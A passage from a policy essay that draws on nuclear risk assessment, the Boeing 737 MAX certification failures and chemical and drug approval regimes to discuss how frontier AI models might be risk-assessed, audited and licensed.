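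The NRC is making further changes. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July on its 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. By September, the NRC was proposing more use of risk information for existing plants as well as new ones (gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In October, it completed its first major reactor rule under the executive order. This narrower rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and War, while the NRC still evaluates safety independently (gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

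### Fukushima and the missing branch

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled almost all of the generators, along with much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

The event tree above would have missed this accident. If a flood at the plant disabled the grid connection, both generators, the batteries and the pump once in 5,000 years, it would add 0.0002 a year to the core damage frequency. That is more than 40 times the total in the table and twice the American benchmark. Better data on generators would not have revealed the problem, because the tree does not include the flood.

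Adding the flood to the list of initiating events is not enough either. If the analyst leaves the other branches alone, the tree still gives a 0.0004 chance that both generators fail, although they are under water, so the flood seems to cause core damage only about once in 50 million years. The analyst has to notice that the flood makes several otherwise unlikely failures certain to happen together. The same wave can also reach every reactor on a site, whereas analysts had usually calculated the risk for one reactor at a time.

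Critics argued after Fukushima that PRA understated the risk shown by experience. One estimate counted six core damage accidents worldwide in 15,400 reactor-years of operation, a rate of about 4 in 10,000 a year. PRAs of American plants typically give about 5 in 100,000, roughly an eighth of that rate. Siu and colleagues reply that the count treats all the world's reactors as identical, whatever their age, design or location, and ignores the improvements made after each accident. The count also depends on whether accidents with a shared cause are treated as independent. It includes three at Fukushima, all caused by one tsunami, and counting them as one would reduce the total from six to four.

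Their reply is a good reason not to use the global rate for a particular American plant, but it does not show that the PRA figure is right. As NRC staff, they were also defending their own agency's method. They accept that analysts should re-examine their models when the two figures differ widely, and that methods for tsunamis were less mature than those for failures inside a plant.

Analysts had been late to recognize other hazards. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led them to build detailed models of fire, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had covered only briefly. Later, a French study found that in some conditions a shut-down reactor can be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. PRA has improved as analysts have learned from such surprises, so its estimates of total risk are most doubtful for a technology that has not yet had many.

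### How many clean tests support a number

AI developers have no long record of component failures, but they can run a model many times and count how often it does something dangerous. If they see no failures, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the time. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above about 3/n, that chance is below 5%. A developer that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

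Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is easy. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour, takes 3 billion such tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait, but someone or something must still judge 3 billion answers. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 4,700 tests to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

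The tests must be independent, and AI tests often are not. Suppose a developer writes 30 dangerous questions and rewords each one 100 times. If the model always treats all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1%. But rewording sometimes matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in wording or format switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The number of independent tests is therefore between 30 and 3,000, and the developer cannot easily determine it.

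The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. But attackers search for a request that works, rather than picking requests at random, and then share it. For everyone who receives it, the failure rate may be close to 100%. Like the wave at Fukushima, a shared attack is a single cause of many failures that would be unlikely to happen together if they were independent.

Even a very low failure rate can mean frequent failures. A model that gives dangerous help once in a billion requests does so about once a day if it receives a billion requests a day.

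### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that AI developers set explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. They wanted developers to use these limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They advised against basing release decisions mainly on whether a model's estimated risk was within the limits, because the estimates were too unreliable. They thought that regulators should eventually set the limits, and that the limits could play a more direct role if the estimates improved.

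Researchers have since tried to produce better estimates. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that combine experts' judgements with AI models' scores on hacking tests. These quantitative models resemble event trees for crime. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack one hospital a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If experts estimate that a new AI model would raise the number of groups to 300, the attacks per group to two a year and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage would rise to $96 million a year, $76 million of it due to the AI model.

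If the experts' three estimates were all too high or all too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be as low as $12 million or as high as $768 million. The low figure is less than the damage without the AI model. A regulator therefore could not fairly ban the model for exceeding a limit of, say, $90 million. The calculation still has some value, because it shows which estimates matter and lets outsiders challenge each one.

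Levy and Perl propose a more direct approach, statistical certification. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer then has to prove by sampling that the system's failure rate stays below that limit. The test requires no access to the system's inner workings.

For a car's automatic brakes, the developer would collect images in which the software correctly recognises a pedestrian. It would make many slightly altered copies of each image, with added glare or scratches, and record the software's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the developer can calculate how often the software would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The developer would then average the results over all the images and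 add a margin for sampling error. The brakes would pass if this upper limit on the failure rate did not exceed the authority's figure.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they have not certified a real braking system, and their formula for the sampling margin suggests that nobody could. If the limit applied to each image, getting the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than 2 billion billion images, or about 73,000 years at a million images a second. They acknowledge that the formula is very cautious. A less cautious one would need far fewer samples, but without the bell-curve assumption it would still require testing on the scale of the rule of three.

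That assumption is weakest for language models. When researchers added random typos to text, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That is accurate for ordinary purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. The method also covers random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. The method is better suited to a narrow system with a clear definition of failure, such as automatic brakes, than to a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon.

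### Useful numbers or false precision?

Setting a numerical limit forces someone to state how much risk is acceptable. The NRC's 0.1% is a political choice, but anyone can read it and argue that it should be lower. Without such a figure, an AI developer makes the same choice privately each time it decides to release a model. Levy and Perl make this point well. Their first stage would be worth having even if the second never worked for frontier AI.

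Nuclear regulators have also shown that a number can be useful even when it is very uncertain. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundredfold range. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is 2.7 times the median because the highest possible values raise it. The NRC compares the average with its guidelines, so greater uncertainty makes the guidelines harder to meet. An AI regulator could use the same rule to give developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty.

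The strongest objection to using PRA for frontier AI is the lack of relevant failure data. PRA works for nuclear power because pumps are much alike even though plants differ, so past failures of one pump are evidence about the next. Siu and colleagues defend the method on these grounds. Frontier AI has no equivalent component, because developers keep replacing their models and attackers keep changing their methods. Expert judgement can fill the gaps, as it did in early PRAs, but some of those early estimates of how often initiating events occur later proved too high. Engineers discovered this by counting power cuts and pump failures as they happened, and nobody can check an estimate of AI-assisted pandemics that way.

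A company that calculates its own risk also has an interest in the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that the NRC made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the studies left out the used fuel stored at reactors. The NRC has since endorsed technical standards and peer review for PRAs. AI risk models have no comparable standards yet, so two honest teams could reach very different estimates of the total risk from the same AI model.

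For now, a law that prohibited any AI model with more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would be unenforceable, because neither the developer nor the regulator could show whether a model exceeded the limit. A legislature could still adopt such a figure as a goal, as the NRC did in 1986, and attach penalties to things that developers can measure, such as how often a model's filters fail on secret test questions held by the regulator. It could also penalize developers when a new model does worse than its predecessor on the same tests, since errors common to both results affect a comparison less.

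The fixed nuclear rules may transfer to AI more easily than the calculations. An AI version of the single-failure criterion would require a developer to switch off each safeguard in turn and show that testers still could not obtain dangerous help. The developer would not need to estimate how often people will try to obtain it. The regulator would have to check that the safeguards were independent. If a developer uses copies of the same model to answer questions and to screen the answers, one trick may defeat both, just as one batch of bad fuel can stop two generators.

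## Aircraft: when the manufacturer does the checking

Even a strict law on risk assessment depends on someone competent to check the assessments. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before any airline may fly it, but the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the detailed checking on the FAA's behalf.

This arrangement has a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA had convened the review panel, with members from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself, because two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Flight-control software contributed to both crashes, and the FAA had not fully understood it when it certified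 the aircraft.

### Grading failures by severity

Under American aircraft certification rules, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the current scale.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
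| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The frequencies are guidance, while the regulation itself uses words, such as "extremely improbable" for catastrophic failures. Its version of the nuclear single-failure criterion is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

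The figure of 1 in a billion comes from British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 in a million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the limit equally among them. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that a calculated probability below 1 in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

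A manufacturer that gives a failure the wrong grade can follow every later step correctly and still build a dangerous aircraft. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, a failure graded "major" may happen up to ten times a year, while one graded "catastrophic" may happen only once in 1,000 years. If a failure would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots stepped in, grading it "major" is as safe as grading it "catastrophic" only if the pilots fail to recover from no more than one in 10,000 such failures. Nobody can show that, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make errors.

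### Why the FAA delegates

Federal law lets the FAA delegate checking to qualified private people. At Boeing, about 1,500 staff worked in the unit that did this, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes. Boeing's engineers knew the designs far better than FAA engineers could, and the FAA would have struggled to hire enough people to replace them. Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate checking.

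The delegates are in an awkward position because they act for the FAA while Boeing pays them. In 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure". Dowling (2021) reported in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Delegates also had to try to settle any concern inside Boeing before going to the FAA's experts.

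### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

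Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, explains that this grade rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem easily, correct it without exceptional skill and, if it continued, follow a procedure they had memorised. The grade also meant that the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so a design relying on one sensor could pass.

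Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would have moved just over one degree, which a pilot could correct. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots don't know which failure is coming. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

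Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In both crashes, the bad sensor reading also triggered alerts about speed and altitude and made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, so the pilots had to work out the cause while several alarms were going off.

A Boeing test contradicted the four-second assumption in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". No rule required Boeing to report the test to the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew of it had done so.

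### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016 it decided to extend the software to low speeds, where the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A full activation now took about nine seconds. If a pilot corrected it and the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

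Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change, but this relied on the old assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing kept the grade at "major". Boeing also failed to update the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment to describe the larger role of MCAS, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

The panel also criticised the arithmetic. For an MCAS failure graded "hazardous", the safety assessment had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It did so partly by multiplying the system's failure rate by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough. The panel believed that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

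### What the FAA knew

In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing delegate agreed with the plan.

The FAA originally kept the review of safety documents on the MCAS software for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but its description was scattered across revisions of older 737 documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and important assumptions appeared only in Boeing's internal papers. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS.

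*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Regulators would therefore have had little to punish under a law that only required companies to complete a process.

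### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by switching off electrical power to the stabiliser, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

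The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had not finalised its report on the first accident when the second happened, according to Gates (2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

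On 10 March 2019, the same kind of sensor fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the stabiliser's power, as the procedure required, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Power seems to have come back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

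Delegation was only part of the cause. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator is sufficiently involved, and believed that MCAS would probably have been designed more safely if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. That is plausible, but the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so FAA engineers might have accepted it too.

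### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate. The FAA must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that the act allows larger fines for unduly pressuring delegates. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size, over two cases that included such pressure.

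Boeing also had to fix MCAS. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated activations and the software's authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues it reviewed. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how an independent expert team evaluated the redesign. Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's recertification simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which concerned the assumption that had failed.

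The evidence on the reform's effects is thin and mixed. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements one of the reform's provisions by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegates to protect them better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. A fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, but the cause was a manufacturing error, so the accident provides little evidence about how well the FAA now checks designs. Fatal crashes, like offshore disasters, are too rare to show within a few years whether the reform worked.

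### When a change should trigger a new assessment

The Changed Product Rule governs new versions of certified aircraft, such as the 737 MAX. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Under the rule, Boeing had to reassess the parts of the MAX that it changed and the parts those changes affected, while other parts could keep meeting older standards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effects and how systems and crew interact. The inspector general still lists a recommendation to update the rule as open.

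AI models change much faster than aircraft. Developers retrain models after release, connect them to new tools and adjust their filters. Reassessing every update in full would be impractical, so the FAA's minimum requirement for modified aircraft is a sensible starting point. It requires the manufacturer to work out how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a short statement that the assessment still holds or a plan for a new one.

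A law would also have to specify which earlier version to compare an update with. Suppose it requires a new assessment when an update raises a model's success rate on dangerous tasks by more than 5 percentage points, and a developer releases monthly updates that each add 2 points. If the developer compares each update with the previous month's version, no update triggers an assessment, although the rate rises by 24 points in a year. Comparing updates with the last fully assessed version would trigger one at the third update, when the total increase reaches 6 points.

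A law could require a new risk assessment whenever a developer gives a model significantly more authority or reduces human supervision. Test scores should not be the only trigger, because a developer can make an unchanged model more dangerous by letting it run code or spend money without human approval, just as Boeing made MCAS more dangerous by letting it move the stabiliser further.

If the developer's safety argument relies on a person stopping the model in time, the assessor should test that person under realistic conditions. Reviewers who know that a harmful action is coming have the same advance warning that Boeing's test pilots had. A better test would insert harmful actions without warning into an ordinary shift, with the usual false alarms.

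### Who should check a frontier model

AI regulators are likely to face a worse version of the FAA's staffing problem, because developers know more about their models and can pay experts more. Private assessors could fill part of the gap. Several US bills would license them, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has proposed AI rules modelled on aviation. But assessors paid by developers have a financial reason to keep them happy.

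An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict matters and that a regulator can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The result may transfer only partly to AI, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about what a model can do, whereas a second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney.

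An independent assessor also needs enough access to find problems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending a model questions and reading its answers is not enough. Assessors who can inspect the model's internal workings can design stronger attacks, and those who can retrain it can check for hidden dangerous abilities. They also need the developer's documents and internal test results. The MAX case especially supports the need for these records, since the 2012 simulator result was in Boeing's files. Developers worry that wider access could leak their models, but assessors could work on the developer's premises or through secured remote systems.

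Evaluators can also lose independence when their access depends on the developer's goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warned that researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and proposed protecting good-faith safety research from both.

Government assessors do not need to win clients, and they may have access to weapons secrets that private firms do not. But working for the government does not guarantee independence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Private firms can recruit faster than governments and can specialise, but there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could ruin a firm.

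The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which developers pay into a fund, the regulator assigns private assessors and pays them from the fund, and government staff repeat some of the tests. The staff would have to repeat a large share, because each frontier AI assessor might do only a few assessments a year. If the regulator rechecked one assessment in ten at random, an assessor who did 50 a year would almost certainly be rechecked at least once, but one who did three would have only a 27% chance. Rechecking half of all assessments would raise that chance to about 88%, but the regulator would need enough skilled staff to run the tests itself.

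## Chemicals and medicines: registration and approval before sale

A company that makes a chemical or medicine usually knows more about its dangers than any regulator. Lawmakers have two main ways to obtain that knowledge before the product goes on sale. Under registration, the company may sell the product once it has submitted safety data. Under approval, or licensing, it must also wait for permission. The difference matters most when the data are inconclusive, because the product can normally still go on sale under registration but not under approval.

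### "No data, no market"

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, forbids companies to make or sell a chemical in the EU without any registration the law requires, under an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a registration dossier that identifies the substance, lists its uses, classifies its hazards, explains how to handle it safely and summarises the relevant studies.

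The requirements grow with the quantity. From 10 tonnes a year, the company must add a chemical safety report, as DGUV, the German association of workplace accident insurers, explains. From 100 tonnes it must also propose longer and more expensive tests, and from 1,000 tonnes, more of them. Companies that make the same substance normally submit their hazard studies together, which spreads the cost and avoids repeating tests on animals.

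Tonnage is a rough proxy for danger, much as training computation is for AI. A company must register a tonne of a mild solvent but not 900 kilograms of a potent poison. The law also counts each company separately, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms, nine tonnes in all, without registering anything. But the tiers have an advantage over a single compute threshold because the demands rise as more people are likely to be exposed. A company that reaches the next tier must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs for that tier. An AI law could similarly require more evidence as a model gains users.

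REACH exempts chemicals used for product research from registration for five years, with possible extensions. The company must notify ECHA and wait two weeks before starting, and ECHA may require that only the staff of named customers handle the substance and that the company collect any leftovers. A similar exemption for AI would cover much internal deployment. It would need strict security conditions, because a company can't recover stolen copies of a model the way it can collect leftover chemicals.

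### How good are the registrations?

ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) explains that REACH makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm. ECHA checks that each dossier is complete, but a registration number does not mean that ECHA agrees with the science. The original law required ECHA to examine at least 5% of dossiers in depth, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. These checks have often found required safety information missing. ECHA concentrates on dossiers that look weak, so these results do not give the failure rate for all dossiers.

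ClientEarth's *No data no market* (2023) reports that companies had registered about 26,000 substances but that "maybe 500", or 2%, were well understood. It adds that companies updated only 10% of registrations each year and that many dossiers lacked basic facts about how people use the chemical. ClientEarth campaigns for stricter rules, and its figure of 500 is rough. An old dossier may also still be accurate, since a chemical's toxicity does not change, even if its uses do. An AI model's dangers can change within weeks as users find new ways to apply it, so an AI register updated at the same rate would be much less useful.

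### When the regulator must prove danger

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden on the government. It let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but it could go ahead if the EPA did nothing. The EPA generally needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could demand tests, and that evidence was hard to get without tests. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would control it.

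The EPA began work on asbestos, which causes lung cancer, in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

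The court accepted that asbestos was toxic but objected mainly that the EPA had compared only two situations, a total ban and no further regulation. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, worked out its costs and benefits, and then considered stricter measures one at a time. To justify a ban, the EPA had to show that nothing milder would reduce the risk enough. Britain's offshore rules instead put the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that a safeguard costs too much.

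Some of the court's criticisms were fair. The EPA had refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, although some of them also caused cancer. It had also counted only the lives saved by the year 2000, then argued that lives saved later justified the expense. For asbestos pipe, the ban would have saved about three lives in that period at $43 million to $76 million each. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so the EPA had probably understated the ban's benefits, but the court would not let it rely on benefits it had not calculated.

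According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the act to be without practical effect after this decision, and the vast majority of chemicals in use have never been tested for safety. Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before a company may manufacture it. It can also order tests more easily and no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option. In March 2024, the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported, 45 years after it began work on a ban.

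An AI regulator working under the 1976 rules would have to show that a model was dangerous and that better filters, identity checks or limited access would not be enough. It would also have to estimate how much harm each of those alternatives would prevent. Even at ten times the EPA's speed on asbestos, the regulator would need a year to issue its ban, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then.

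### How medicines reach the market

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto. Its first author, Daniel Carpenter, is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An American drug company first tests a new molecule on animals. It then needs the FDA's clearance to begin human trials, which normally have three phases. Phase I looks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large dossier to the FDA, which decides whether the drug may be sold. After approval, the FDA can require more trials, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

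The trial phases limit how many people a bad drug can hurt while evidence is limited, but they can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure cannot rule out a true rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, it could cause liver failure in hundreds of them, which is why monitoring continues after approval.

The United States adopted this system slowly. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials act against mislabelled medicines already on sale. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, they tested Clark Stanley's snake oil liniment in 1916, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined him $20.

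In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days, the company could begin selling.

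Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that deadline. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. The company had meanwhile given samples to over 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, ended automatic approval when the deadline passed, and tightened the rules for testing drugs on people.

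Approval also affects what companies do long before the regulator decides. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the FDA because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that fines are a weaker incentive, since wealthy technology companies budget for them. This seems right for a company earning billions from a model, unless the fines are a large share of its revenue.

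### Who wins when the evidence is unclear

| Rules | The company has no safety data | The data are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals before 2016 | It can usually sell | It can usually sell |
| REACH registration | It cannot sell | It can usually sell |
| US medicines since 1962 | It cannot sell | It cannot sell |

Under REACH, authorities can still restrict substances or require special authorisation for the most worrying ones, but most chemicals never reach that stage.

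In 2025, tests of whether some AI models could help people make biological weapons were inconclusive, and the developers released the models with extra safeguards. A rule like REACH would have allowed this as long as they filed the test results, but a rule like the FDA's would have made them wait until they could show that the safeguards were good enough.

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. It accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug that extends life, because the patients who bear the risk also receive the benefit. An AI regulator would have to weigh a model's usefulness to millions of people against a small chance of killing others who never used it, and no trial could settle that trade-off.

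### Trade secrets

Regulators can judge only the data they receive, which companies may regard as trade secrets. American pesticide makers must register their products with the EPA and submit safety studies. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to disclose most health and safety data. It also allowed the agency to rely on one company's studies when judging a competitor's product, after the first company had ten years of exclusive use. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies, sued.

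In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law said when the company submitted each study.

- From October 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might disclose its data and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell. That was not a taking.
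- Before October 1972, the law had promised nothing about secrecy, so disclosing data from that period was not a taking either.
- Between those dates, the law had guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Disclosing them now could be a taking, but Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, not to block the disclosure.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that before 1972 a company in a heavily regulated industry had little reason to expect secrecy. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, when the majority thought it reasonable to expect secrecy. Her objection could matter for AI developers that have voluntarily given governments information. Their industry has had little regulation, so a court might find they had more reason than Monsanto to expect secrecy.

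A California law is now testing these principles. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over the law and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The law makes no exception for trade secrets, and LawAI traces the constitutional argument to *Monsanto*. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reported that the dispute was going to a federal appeals court.

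xAI has one argument that Monsanto lacked for its later studies. It was already selling Grok when the duty began, so it had to reveal something about its existing data or leave a very large market. On the other hand, a high-level summary may give competitors little they can use. A confidential filing with a regulator would be easier to defend than either publication or sharing with competitors, which were the uses at issue in *Monsanto*.

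### Proposals to register and license AI models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed regulating frontier AI through safety standards, reporting to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper suggested that standards should at least require a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, safeguards matched to the assessed risk, and a new assessment when important information emerges. Enforcement could begin with voluntary certification and progress to fines. For the most dangerous activities, a developer might need a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps another to train it.

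Their case for licensing development is that a model can do damage before release if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. They point out that American companies need special certificates to fly experimental aircraft and that laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023.

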